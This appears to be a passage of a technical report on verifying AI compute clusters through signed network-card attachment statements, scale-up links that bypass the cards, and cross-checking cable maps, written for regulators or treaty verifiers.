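A BlueField's operator and its manufacturer are usually different companies. With Nitro, Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the chip, and AWS writes, signs and installs the firmware and runs the data centre. AWS would also sign any statement about the network.

AWS can update the cards' main control firmware while the cards are running, with almost no noticeable effect on tenants. A measurement taken at the last restart might therefore describe an older version, so the signed evidence would have to cover live updates too to be useful to a verifier.

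NVIDIA has some of the same power over a BlueField. It could sign firmware that reports false neighbours, or certify a key that belongs to no genuine card. A US regulator checking a cloud company that buys NVIDIA's cards might accept this risk. In a treaty between the United States and a rival, the rival might not trust either NVIDIA or AWS, since both are American. A signature from a switch made in another country would give the verifier some independent evidence about the same cable.

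### The NCC Group review

According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, in the last quarter of 2022 to review Nitro's architecture and specific security claims about it. NCC Group published the result on 3 May 2023.

The review covered the commands that AWS staff use to manage Nitro servers. It also covered the processes by which AWS develops, deploys and manages the software behind them. NCC Group compared this design with seven claims, which Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists:

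1. AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying server.
2. No management command can access customer content on the server.
3. Employees have no way to access customer content on the server's own storage or on encrypted storage volumes.
4. Employees have no way to access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Management commands always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs access to these commands.
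7. Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can install code directly.

NCC Group found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" these claims, "as a matter of design". It also found no other way for AWS to access the servers.

This is good evidence that AWS takes the threat from its own employees seriously. But none of the seven claims covers whether a card reports its network connections truthfully. The seventh comes closest, since it would prevent a single employee from secretly installing a false reporting program. AWS as a company could still test and sign such a program and deploy it through the authorised service without breaking any of the claims.

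An architecture review also cannot establish that every server in use follows the design. Redford and Kuan include a disclaimer that NCC Group's services do not guarantee that a system is secure. AWS (2026) points to limits on operator access in its service terms, which are legally binding but are promises to customers about their data.

### What AWS proved about the Nitro Isolation Engine

The Nitro Isolation Engine separates virtual machines from one another and from the rest of the Nitro Hypervisor. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes it as a small program beneath the hypervisor that controls which parts of memory each virtual machine can reach. AWS announced it in December 2025 and later released it on all servers with its Graviton5 processor (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*).

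AWS used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 in 2026. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* compares their scale to that of seL4, an earlier operating system kernel with a proof of correctness. AWS proved three main types of property:

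- **Functional correctness.** The code follows its specification. It also finishes every operation and has no memory-safety or runtime errors.
- **Confidentiality.** Suppose two system states, *s* and *s*′, differ only in the private data of one virtual machine. An observer then sees the same thing in both cases, apart from information that the specification allows the machine to release.
- **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of another.

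The proofs do not yet cover the whole program. Chong, Dockins and colleagues say the proofs cover power management, various utility commands, the main commands for managing virtual machines, and part of the code for handling memory faults and other errors. They plan to add the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs and network adapters. Mulligan had earlier announced that the proof of correctness covered "all operations", but their list is a safer guide because it is later and more detailed. The proofs also assume, among other things, that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, work correctly.

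The Isolation Engine runs on the host's processor, so these proofs cover the separation between virtual machines, not the Nitro card. A bare-metal tenant does not use the hypervisor. To rely on an attachment statement, the verifier would need a proof about the card's own software, perhaps that the reporting program always signs the exact port information the hardware provides. Even that proof could not show that a neighbouring device had reported its correct name.

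AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. The same access to the Nitro cards' firmware would let a verifier look for code that reports falsely, but the verifier would still need evidence that the cards were running that firmware.

### Operators who open the hardware

Someone with physical access to the card can attack its signing key directly. Researchers have extracted secrets from commercial secure processors by measuring their power use during calculations. They have also made chips skip a security check by briefly disturbing their power supply, and recorded the data passing between a processor and its memory. Some such attacks have recovered attestation keys from widely used server processors, with equipment that a small laboratory could afford.

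The consequences depend on which secret the attacker obtains. On the BlueField-3, DICE derives each start-up stage's secret from the previous secret and a hash of the stage's code. An attacker with an early secret could run different firmware but supply the hash of approved firmware, and so derive the key that the approved firmware should have. The attacker could then use that key to sign false measurements on any computer. But each card has its own secrets, so the attacker would have to repeat the physical work for every card.

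Moving a card is easier than extracting its key. An operator could move the declared card from its server to an otherwise empty machine, connect it to the declared switch, and put a different card in the original server. The declared card would then sign true statements about its own cable, but the server's accelerators would be using a different cable.

Both products protect against altered firmware, which is one form of tamper evidence. NVIDIA's secure boot stops or enters a special state if a check fails, and a Nitro server with altered firmware goes out of service. But neither NVIDIA's descriptions of secure boot and attestation nor AWS's description of the Nitro components mentions a seal or sensor to record that someone has opened a card. AWS's systems also report altered firmware to AWS, not to an outsider.

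On Outposts, the servers it installs at customers' sites, AWS adds a device called a Nitro Security Key, which helps protect the encryption key for the controller's drive. This suggests that AWS relies partly on its control of the building to protect servers in its own data centres.

Inspectors could add their own seals and open a random sample of servers. If they check a fraction *f* of the cards and the operator has tampered with *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

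*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Random inspections are much better at finding widespread tampering than a few altered cards. Suppose an operator has altered five cards out of 10,000 to hide a link between two clusters, and that inspectors always recognise tampering when they open a server. Checking 500 cards at random would give them only a 23 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, and they would have to check about 3,700 to raise the chance to 90 percent. If the operator had altered 500 cards, a check of 500 would almost certainly find at least one.

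### What the cards add despite these weaknesses

Without signed statements, the operator may instead list its connections by hand. Many employees could change such a list, and leaving out a cable could be an honest mistake. A card with a reporting program would list its ports automatically. To make it report a false neighbour, someone would have to change the program, the card or the information that reaches it. An investigator who found a program written to hide a link would have strong evidence of intent.

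Fewer people could make that change, too. On a BlueField, it would take an administrator's login or physical access. At AWS, a false program would have to pass through the company's testing, signing and deployment systems. This would probably involve several employees, any of whom might report it, and create records that a court could demand.

The cards would be most useful to a government that trusts the cloud company but not its tenants. The company could then maintain the cards and pass on their reports, while a tenant who wanted to hide a connection would have to break into the card. The table assumes each card has a reporting program, which neither product includes today.

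| Adversary | BlueField, default mode | BlueField, zero-trust mode | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant who controls the host | Weak protection. The tenant can replace or turn off the Arm software. | Good protection if the card has current patches and the management network is separate. | Good protection, built into every server. |
| Operator using administration tools | Weak protection. The operator can install a false reporting program or turn off the Arm software. | The same as in default mode. | Good protection against one dishonest employee, but almost none against AWS as a company. |
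| Operator who tampers with hardware | Weak protection. The operator can move the card or try to extract its key, and NVIDIA describes no physical seal. | The same as in default mode. | Weak protection. AWS controls the building and the card's design, and describes no seal that an outsider could check. |

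## GPU-to-GPU links the card cannot see

Even an untampered card can report only on its own ports and the ports it controls. Accelerators also exchange data over links that never reach a network card. In a GB200 rack, these links provide about 92 percent of the communication capacity. An operator can also add more paths, such as an extra network card in a free slot, and the declared cards cannot reliably detect them.

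### NVLink in a server and in a rack

According to NVIDIA, a DGX H100 or H200 server contains eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which pass NVLink data from one GPU to another. The network cards connect to the GPUs over PCIe and neither carry nor count this data.

In an eight-GPU server, GPU-to-GPU links bypass the card only inside the chassis. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of B300 servers in which each GPU has 18 NVLink links inside the server and one 800-gigabit back-end port. Any group of more than eight GPUs has to use the back-end network, where a card could report the connection.

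The GB200 NVL72 extends NVLink to a whole rack. Besides its 18 compute trays, the rack has nine switch trays with two NVLink switch chips each. According to NVIDIA, every GPU has 18 links, one to each chip. The rack's 72 GPUs therefore have 1,296 NVLink connections, compared with 144 fast ports on its network cards. Each compute tray is in effect a server, so transfers between GPUs in different trays are server-to-server traffic that bypasses the network cards.

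BlueField Astra does not make these links visible to the card. NVIDIA treats NVLink as a separate scale-up network and describes Astra as controlling only the front-end and back-end networks.

### The share of a GB200 rack's capacity that cards could describe

NVIDIA's published speeds for NVLink and for network cards are not directly comparable. Its GB200 specifications list 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, counting both directions. Its DGX GB200 specifications list 400 gigabits per second per ConnectX-7 card, counting one direction. Converting bits to bytes without also adjusting for direction makes NVLink appear 36 times as fast as the card, when it is 18 times as fast.

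In one direction, the figures for each GPU are:

- NVLink: 1.8 terabytes per second ÷ 2 = 900 gigabytes per second
- ConnectX-7: 400 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 50 gigabytes per second

NVLink is therefore 18 times faster. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from a chip research firm, also gives 900 gigabytes per second in one direction. The table extends the comparison to the whole rack but excludes the slow management ports.

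| Link | Per GPU, one direction | Whole rack, one direction | Share of rack total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 64.8 TB/s | 92.3% |
| Back end, ConnectX-7 | 50 GB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 5.1% |
| Front end, BlueField-3 | 25 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 2.6% |

Perfect statements from every ConnectX and BlueField card in the rack would cover less than 8 percent of the rack's capacity. Statements from the BlueField cards alone would cover less than 3 percent.

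Newer racks have faster network cards, which narrows the gap between NVLink and network bandwidth. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports the same 130 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for the GB300 NVL72, but NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists its back-end cards at 800 gigabits per second, so the ratio falls to nine. Both figures double in the Vera Rubin NVL72, to 260 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for the rack and 1.6 terabits per second of back-end bandwidth for each GPU, according to James, so the ratio stays at nine.

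These figures are link capacities, and how much traffic each link actually carries depends on the software. Engineers usually place the most demanding exchanges, such as those in tensor parallelism, on the fastest links. The cards' share of traffic could therefore be even smaller than their share of capacity.

### Scale-up links from AMD, AWS and Google

AMD's Helios rack connects 72 GPUs through UALoE, a scale-up link that uses Ethernet technology but does not send traffic through a network card. Each GPU has 18 connections of its own, which lead to separate switch trays. AMD gives a total bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second without specifying whether this counts both directions. If it does, each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second in one direction, six times the 300 gigabytes per second of its back-end cards. If it doesn't, each GPU has 12 times the bandwidth of those cards.

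Helios operators can also divide the 72 GPUs into separate groups in software. Merging two groups would not change a card's statement, so a verifier would have to assume that all 72 GPUs could work together.

AMD's older eight-GPU servers have no scale-up switch. Xu and colleagues describe the MI300X platform as a full mesh, in which every GPU has a direct link to each of the other seven. Only the two GPUs that a link connects could report on it.

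AWS's Nitro cards carry a server's back-end traffic but not its scale-up traffic, which travels over NVLink in GB200 systems and over NeuronLink in Trainium2 systems. NeuronLink joins 16 accelerators in one server, or 64 across the four servers of a Trn2 UltraServer. The Nitro cards in those four servers could accurately report every cable to a leaf switch without detecting the data that accelerators exchange between servers over NeuronLink.

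Google's TPUs form the largest scale-up system Xu and colleagues describe. The ports for the Inter-Chip Interconnect are on the TPU itself. In the Ironwood generation, up to 9,216 chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect. Each chip links to at most six neighbours, and data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. Some generations also include optical circuit switches, which can redirect a link without anyone moving a cable.

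### Accelerators with network ports on the chip

Some accelerators also have built-in back-end ports, so the network card can observe even less. Intel's Gaudi 3 has 24 Ethernet ports on the chip, each running at 200 gigabits per second. In the usual eight-accelerator server, 21 of them connect to the other seven accelerators and three connect to a switch outside the server. A DPU in that server would be on the front-end network only. The switch could record the hardware addresses of the accelerators' ports, but that evidence would come from the switch, not from a card in the server.

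Huawei's Ascend 910 has a similar design, with two dies (pieces of silicon) that each have seven connections to Huawei's Unified Bus (UB) and a separate interface for the back-end network. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system with 384 of these accelerators, 192 CPUs and three networks. Each of its 48 servers has a DPU called the Qingtian card.

| Network | What it connects | Passes through the Qingtian DPU |
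|---|---|---|
| UB | All accelerators and ordinary processors in the system | No |
| RDMA, the back-end network | Accelerators in this system and in others | No |
| VPC, the front-end network | The servers to storage, management and outside services | Yes |

Both networks that link accelerators therefore bypass the DPU. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) puts UB's bandwidth at several times that of the back-end network. UB's switch layout implies 48 servers × 7 switch chips × 16 links = 5,376 links between the servers and the central switches, and a Qingtian card carries none of them.

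The Qingtian card does run a software agent that manages the settings of UB and back-end links, much as the BlueField-4 manages SuperNICs under Astra. Huawei might be able to extend this agent to report each link's neighbour, but the paper describes the agent as configuring links and helping to place jobs, not as producing signed evidence.

To generate answers with its large language model DeepSeek-R1 on NVIDIA H800 servers, DeepSeek spreads the model over 144 GPUs in 18 servers, which communicate over 400-gigabit InfiniBand. On CloudMatrix384, Huawei spreads the same model over 160 accelerators, the equivalent of 20 full servers, which communicate over UB. Cards could report the InfiniBand links between DeepSeek's servers, but they would miss the UB links that serve the same purpose in Huawei's system.

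### Undeclared paths out of a server

All the links described so far appear in the manufacturers' documents, so a verifier can at least take them into account. An operator could also add a path that appears in no document. The simplest is an additional network card:

1. The operator puts the card in a free PCIe slot and runs a fibre from it to an undeclared switch.
2. Software on the host gives the card the address of a region of GPU memory.
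3. The card reads that region directly over PCIe and sends the data out through the fibre.

Petrie and Aarne point out that NVIDIA's GPUs already support this kind of access by other companies' devices. They add that the current version of NVIDIA's confidential computing, a mode that protects a GPU's data from the host, blocks this access. An operator could, however, leave that mode off.

Free slots are easy to find. Petrie and Aarne count eight PCIe slots for drives in each NVL72 tray, some of which may be unused. Lenovo Press, Lenovo's technical publisher, lists full-width slots in the company's GB300 tray that can take additional network cards. It rates each slot at 128 gigabytes per second, again counting both directions. One slot can therefore supply a 400-gigabit card at full speed, but an 800-gigabit card needs two.

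One such card would be enough to carry averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. At two bytes each, the gradients of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit link could transfer in about 16 seconds. That delay would slow down ordinary training, which combines gradients at every step, but would matter much less for methods that combine them every few minutes.

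Servers that share a PCIe switch can exchange data without using a network card. A PCIe switch normally connects several devices to one host, but some models can also make part of one server's memory appear as a device in another. A processor or GPU in the second server can then write directly into the first server's memory. Ordinary PCIe cables are only a few metres long, which limits this path to nearby servers.

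*Co-Fabric* (2026) shows that a bus, a connection normally found inside a computer, can be fast enough for training across servers. Its designers used copper cables and retimers, chips that clean up a weakening signal, to connect 64 accelerators belonging to different hosts. They measured higher bandwidth than on an Ethernet-based back-end network and a nearly proportional speedup in training. They plan to extend the system to several racks.

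Accelerators can also send data through the host's main processors. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a way around limits on direct links between chips, with some loss of performance, and suggest slowing PCIe to discourage it. NVIDIA's early DGX-1 already used PCIe between GPUs that had no direct NVLink connection to each other.

How much a route through the processors hides depends on where the data leaves the server. If the data leaves through a DPU, the attachment statement lists the port, but traffic measurements are still needed to recognise training data in what looks like storage traffic. If the data leaves through an undeclared card, nothing in the statement indicates this.

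### PCIe inventories and DOCA Argus

A list of every PCIe device in the server would show an extra network card, but a DPU cannot compile that list by itself. The host's processors discover PCIe devices by sending configuration requests, which an ordinary card can answer but cannot send to other devices. The DPU would have to get the list from the host's operating system, from the server's BMC or by reading the host's memory.

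The tenant controls the operating system, so a list from it is only as trustworthy as the tenant. The BMC is harder for a tenant to alter, but the operator administers it. Under Astra, the BlueField-4 could list the declared SuperNICs on its own, but it has no direct connection to an extra card in another slot.

Reading the host's memory is more promising, because the card can do it without the host's cooperation. Argus, NVIDIA's memory inspection service for BlueField, already works this way. NVIDIA's examples of its output include new processes, the network connections of suspicious programs, and hashes of running programs and the libraries they load. The examples don't include PCIe devices, but Linux keeps its device list in memory, so NVIDIA could probably extend Argus to read it.

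Such a list would be useful against a tenant who does not expect the check. A tenant who does could defeat it in several ways:

- Someone who controls the operating system can delete a device from its list and keep using the device through a custom driver.
- NVIDIA's guide requires the host to enable its IOMMU, a unit that translates the memory addresses devices use. The host normally controls the translation, so it might be able to redirect the card's reads to a harmless copy of the list.
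- The replies cross other components on their way to the card. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake them.

The operating system's record of network connections is weaker evidence than a device list. Accelerators' back-end traffic bypasses most of the operating system's networking software, so it may be missing from that record.

The operator has an easier option than any of these, which is to have an administrator replace Argus with a version that leaves out the extra card. Argus's results are therefore best treated as leads. If Argus lists a device that is missing from the server's parts list, inspectors know which server to open, but the server may still have an undeclared card even if the two lists match.

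Physical inspection is much more reliable here, because a working network card needs a slot and a cable, and an inspector can find both. Inspectors could compare each server with its parts list and seal the empty slots. They would need to repeat the check, since adding a card takes only minutes.

### Whether the blind area ends at the rack

There is a good argument that scale-up links matter less than their bandwidth suggests. NVLink in a GB200 rack runs over passive copper cables, which work only over a few metres at these speeds. A verifier could therefore treat the rack as one machine and assume that its 72 GPUs always work together. Any larger cluster would need links between racks, and those links use network cards. The hidden links would conceal how the GPUs in a rack cooperate, but not how many GPUs a cluster contains.

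This argument is sound for the GB200 NVL72 as NVIDIA sells it, provided inspectors have counted the GPUs and found no undeclared cards. The assumption can only overestimate how many GPUs are working together, which is the safer error for a verifier enforcing a limit. But its usefulness depends on how much computation fits inside one scale-up system.

The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations gives a useful comparison. If a system has *N* accelerators, each with a peak speed of *F* operations per second, and uses 40 percent of that speed, the time to reach the threshold is

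*t* = 10<sup>25</sup> / (0.4 × *N* × *F*)

The table uses this formula with the peak 16-bit speeds that Xu and colleagues list. The total speed for the Atlas 950, Huawei's successor to CloudMatrix384, comes from Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. That total appears to be for 8-bit numbers, which would make the Atlas 950's time look shorter next to the others.

| Scale-up system | Accelerators | Peak operations per second | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
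|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-GPU B200 server | 8 | 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 44 years |
| 72 GPUs of B200 speed, about one GB200 rack | 72 | 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 years |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.6 years |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5 weeks |
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | 2.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2 weeks |

Training a model above the threshold on one GB200 rack would take too long, so a developer would have to use links that network cards can report. On a full Ironwood system, a developer could train such a model in two weeks without sending any data between accelerators through a network card.

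The largest of these systems also extend far beyond a rack. CloudMatrix384 occupies 16 racks, four of which contain only switches. Techzine reports that a full Atlas 950 takes up 160 cabinets and about 1,000 square metres. Huawei connects those cabinets with optical fibre, which reaches farther than copper.

NVIDIA also plans to extend NVLink beyond one rack. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) traces the growth of NVIDIA's scale-up systems from 8 GPUs to 72, with 1,152 planned. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that the Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576 will connect eight 72-GPU racks into one NVLink system with copper and optical links. NVIDIA has built a working prototype based on the older GB200 architecture. The one-rack limit therefore applies to the products NVIDIA sells today, not to NVLink itself.

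Optical scale-up links also create a new way to hide a cluster. An operator could declare two groups of racks as separate systems and then run fibres between their scale-up switches. Every network card would still report the same neighbours. A verifier who assumed that scale-up links were too short to connect the two groups would count them as two systems instead of one.

The design of a link can limit how many accelerators it connects, even where cable length does not. UALink, an open scale-up standard, gives each accelerator a 10-bit number, so a system can have at most 1,024 of them. According to Xu and colleagues, UALink also forbids links between switches. Unified Bus 2.0 has 32-bit addresses within a system and 128-bit addresses between systems, which leaves no practical limit on the number of accelerators. Even the UALink limit would hold only if the operator could not change the switches'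 firmware so that they stopped following the standard.

### Devices that could report scale-up links

The best evidence about these links would come from the scale-up switches. NVIDIA's sixth-generation NVLink switch chip can already provide signed evidence of its firmware. If a switch also signed a list of its ports and neighbours, that list could reveal a fibre link to another system.

Management software already holds much of the information about these links. Xu and colleagues explain that NVLink, UALink and Unified Bus each rely on central management software, which assigns addresses, discovers connections and programs the switches' routes. AMD's management software for Helios also collects measurements from the switches. But the operator runs this software, so an outsider would have no more reason to trust its map of the links than the operator's own list.

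Google's arrangement would be harder to use because the software that sets up routes between TPUs runs inside the user's job, and the user may be the party under investigation. Data also passes from chip to chip without a conventional switch, so for links outside the optical circuit switches, the TPUs would have to sign the statements.

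## Combining the statements of many servers into a map of the cluster

A verifier who collects attachment statements from every server and leaf switch can compare the statements from the two ends of each cable. This exposes a false statement unless the device at the other end gives a matching one. The resulting map can show that a link exists but can't rule out other links, so the verifier also needs an independent inventory of the equipment and some random inspections.

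### Matching the two ends of each cable

Building a map from signed reports predates the DPU. Routers that use OSPF, a common routing protocol, announce their own links and combine all the announcements into a map. *OSPF with Digital Signatures* (Murphy, 1997) proposed signing the announcements because they pass through other routers, which may be faulty or subverted. The signature stops those routers from altering an announcement, but a subverted router can still sign a false one about its own links.

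For an AI cluster, the procedure could be as follows:

1. The verifier picks a nonce and a time window, such as 14:00 to 14:10, and sends the nonce to every card and switch in the inventory.
2. The verifier collects the statements and rejects any with an invalid signature, unapproved firmware, the wrong nonce or a time outside the window.
3. The verifier writes each remaining entry as a pair (*a*, *b*), meaning that port *a* reports port *b* at the other end of its cable. A port with no cable becomes (*a*, empty).
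4. For each pair (*a*, *b*), the verifier looks up the entry for port *b*.
5. The link is confirmed if that entry is (*b*, *a*). It is one-sided if port *b* has no valid entry, and contradictory if port *b* reports a different neighbour or no cable.

The switches have to sign statements too. Otherwise, every link would be reported from only one end, and the only conflict a verifier could find would be two cards reporting the same switch port.

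### An example with eight servers

Suppose a cluster has eight servers with one back-end port each. The operator declares that servers 1 to 4 connect to ports 1 to 4 of leaf switch X, and servers 5 to 8 to ports 1 to 4 of leaf switch Y. In fact, the operator has connected server 6 to an undeclared switch and installed a program on server 6's card to report switch Y instead. Server 3's card does not reply.

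| Card's statement | Leaf switch's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cards 1, 2 and 4 report ports 1, 2 and 4 of X | X reports the same three cards | Three confirmed links |
| Card 3 sends nothing | X reports card 3 on port 3 | One-sided |
| Cards 5, 7 and 8 report ports 1, 3 and 4 of Y | Y reports the same three cards | Three confirmed links |
| Card 6 reports port 2 of Y | Y reports that port 2 is empty | Contradictory |

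Switch X's statement is some evidence that server 3 is where it should be, and server 3's card may have sent no statement only because it crashed. In a real server with more ports, though, the card could have a second cable that switch X can't detect.

An inspector cannot tell from the statements alone whether card 6's or switch Y's statement about port 2 is wrong, but can find out by following one cable.

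The operator could have avoided the contradiction by also falsifying switch Y's statement. This would require defeating the protections on two devices instead of one, but the verifier would then list a nonexistent link as confirmed.

### Repairs and recabling

Operators already compare cabling with a plan, as Oracle does for InfiniBand. NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool installs a small program on each switch and server to check the links every 10 seconds. The program reports changes as they occur, and otherwise sends a report every 10 minutes. A central program flags errors such as a wrong neighbour, a wrong port, an extra cable or a missing report. NVIDIA's *Prescriptive Topology Manager* describes switch software that uses LLDP to make a similar comparison each time a link goes up or down.

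Frequent checks are useful because large clusters keep changing. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Only some faults involve a cable. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes faults in AMD's Pollara network cards that engineers fixed by restarting the card or port, or by cleaning or replacing the transceiver.

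A repair can make two true statements conflict. Suppose card 4 reports at 14:02 that it is connected to port 4 of switch X, and a technician moves that cable to a spare server at 14:05. At 14:07, switch X reports that the spare server is connected to port 4. Both statements were true when the devices signed them, but the procedure marks the link as contradictory.

A dishonest operator could also exploit the window by plugging server 6 into switch Y when the verifier's request arrives and moving the cable back afterwards. To prevent this, each statement could include the time at which the link last came up. If the verifier sends the request at time *t*, a link that came up at *u* and that the device reported at *s* must have existed at *t* whenever

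*u* ≤ *t* ≤ *s*

If every link passes this test, all the links existed at the same moment. A cable plugged in after the request would fail it. A link that happened to restart during the window would also fail, so the verifier would sometimes have to repeat the request.

Replacing a card causes a different problem, because the new card has a new key that nobody has yet tied to that server. O'Gara and colleagues point out that any scheme for checking a cluster's configuration has to allow for swapped units. A verifier could list the new card's links as provisional until an inspector has visited. With several repairs a day, inspectors might check only a sample, and an operator could use a genuine repair as cover for adding a hidden cable.

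### Links beyond the leaf switches

In the example, the cards report only switches X and Y. A verifier could not tell from their statements whether the eight servers form one cluster or two separate clusters of four, and a rule on cluster size would depend on this difference. The cables between the leaf and spine switches determine which it is, and no server's card is attached to those cables.

The best evidence would come from the switches. If all the leaf and spine switches sign statements, the verifier can match their ports the same way it matches the servers' ports.

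If they do not, the cards could send each other test messages. For example, card 1 sends a random number to card 5 through its back-end port. Card 5 signs the number, its own identity and the port the number arrived on, and returns the result for card 1 to include in its next statement.

A valid reply proves that some path connects the two cards. Because the verifier has already confirmed most of the links to the leaf switches, this one reply shows that the servers on X can exchange data with those on Y, so the verifier doesn't need to test all 28 pairs of servers. A missing reply proves very little, because an operator who controls the switches can block test messages while letting training traffic through.

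Even a successful test does not show which route the message took. It might have crossed the declared spine switch, an undeclared one or a relay. Modern AI networks also change routes constantly. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes adaptive routing, which spreads traffic evenly over a leaf switch's links to the spine, so two consecutive test messages may take different paths.

Engineers at the IETF have discussed standards for attesting the path a packet takes. The IETF concluded a second exploratory stage of this work in May 2025, according to its *Network Attestation for Secured foRwarding (nasr)*. The minutes of a March 2025 IETF meeting include a warning that proof of transit, meaning evidence that a packet passed through certain devices, does not show that the packet never left the approved path. A verifier looking for a hidden cluster would have the same difficulty, because a switch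 could deliver a message correctly and also send a copy elsewhere.

### Randomised checks on ordinary traffic

Equipment on the path could also treat a test message differently from training data, as a relay can with LLDP. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme, randomised network verification, that puts the test inside the ordinary traffic. They propose it for accelerators fitted with a secure processor that monitors their work, as a cheaper alternative to authenticating everything:

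1. When two devices open a channel, they privately share a secret key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks of data the sender will authenticate. For example, the sender might repeatedly draw a number between 0 and 2*N* and skip that many blocks, which averages out at about one authenticated block in *N*.
3. Every block carries what looks like a signature, but only the chosen blocks have a real one.
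4. The receiver checks a random selection of the real signatures. An attacker who has obtained an extra device therefore cannot use it to find out which blocks are safe to change.

If the receiver checks a fraction *c* of the real signatures, someone who alters *j* blocks at random escapes detection with a probability of about

(1 − *c*/*N*)<sup>*j*</sup>

With *N* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, a single altered block would escape detection 99.5 percent of the time, but 1,000 altered blocks would all escape only 0.7 percent of the time. The scheme is therefore much better at protecting bulk data, such as the averaged gradients of a large model, than short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating the most important blocks.

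If the cryptographic hardware ran only for the chosen blocks, an attacker might identify those blocks by observing its activity, so it would probably have to run all the time. The response to a bad signature should be partly random, or an attacker could sacrifice one device to learn which changes go unnoticed.

The scheme leaves the traffic unencrypted, so an undeclared device on the path could copy gradients to a hidden cluster without altering a block. The device could not easily insert the hidden cluster's own gradients into the channel, however. Two clusters training one model together need to exchange gradients in both directions, so the scheme would still hinder them unless they had another cable for the return traffic.

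Petrie and Aarne's proposal, encrypted cluster formation, is a more detailed version of O'Gara and colleagues' suggestion to encrypt outgoing traffic. The operator first declares, by unique identifier, which devices may send data to which others, and only the declared recipients can decrypt the data. In one version, an outside authority approves the list before releasing the recipients' public keys. This would give the authority a map of permitted communication that did not depend on the route the data takes, but every accelerator would need new hardware.

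### Amazon's EC2 topology interface

EC2, AWS's server rental service, already gives customers some information about the network above their own machines. AWS's *Introducing the Instance Topology API for ML and HPC workloads* (2023) describes the API as a way for customers to find which of their instances are close together and so reduce communication time.

For each running instance, the interface returns a list of three or four network nodes, from the top of the network down to the node the instance connects to. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works* gives an example with four instances. Instances 1 and 2 share a node in the bottom layer, instance 3 shares only the middle and top nodes with them, and instance 4 shares only the top node. Similar lists for the eight servers above would show whether switches X and Y connect to a common node higher up, which the cards cannot establish.

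The interface's answers are less specific than an attachment statement. NVIDIA's *AWS Topology Provider*, the documentation for software that uses the interface, says that each network identifier stands for a group of physical switches. The interface does not report port numbers, link speeds or cables, and it leaves out any node with no instances beneath it.

According to AWS's *InstanceTopology*, AWS also hashes the nodes' names differently for each account, even when the accounts' instances run on the same server. A verifier therefore could not combine two customers' answers to find out whether their clusters share a switch.

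The answers are not signed. A response from AWS's *DescribeInstanceTopology* contains only the instances, a token for fetching the next page of results and a request number. The request has no field for a nonce. The customer can be fairly confident that an answer came from AWS because it arrives over a secure connection, but could edit the answer before showing it to anyone else.

AWS does sign other documents. *Verify the instance identity document for an Amazon EC2 instance* describes three signatures that customers can use to check an instance's identity, and NitroTPM documents can include a nonce. AWS could probably sign topology answers in a similar way. A regulator who trusts AWS could then check a tenant's account of its cluster against the signed answers, but those answers would still be AWS's description of its own network.

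### Why the map cannot rule out other links

A map of connections could support two opposite claims, both of which appear in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A data centre's operator might want to prove that all the accelerators it bought are networked together, and therefore that none have gone to another site. Or a user might want to prove, in return for lighter checks, that its devices form only small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside.

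Attachment statements are well suited to supporting the claim that all the accelerators are connected, because each confirmed link is evidence for it. The claim about small clusters is much harder to support because it depends on certain links not existing.

Nesterenko and Tixeuil, in *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, prove that no exchange of messages can reliably reveal a link between two dishonest devices. Their argument compares two networks:

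1. In one network, devices *q* and *r* have no link between them and every device is honest. An observer correctly concludes that there is no link.
2. The other network is the same except that *q* and *r* do have a link. Both are dishonest and send exactly the messages they would have sent without it.
3. The observer receives the same messages in both cases and so reaches the same conclusion, which is wrong for the second network.

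The proof is for systems without cryptography, but signatures do not help here because *q* and *r* can sign the same false statements with their own keys.

An honest report from one end is enough to expose a link, provided the verifier has a full list of devices and ports. The verifier must then mark every listed port as confirmed, empty or needing investigation. If a cable runs from an honest switch to an undeclared server, the switch reports a neighbour that has no valid statement, and the link appears as one-sided. Links can stay hidden only between two dishonest ports or on ports missing from the list, such as those of an extra network card or a scale-up link.

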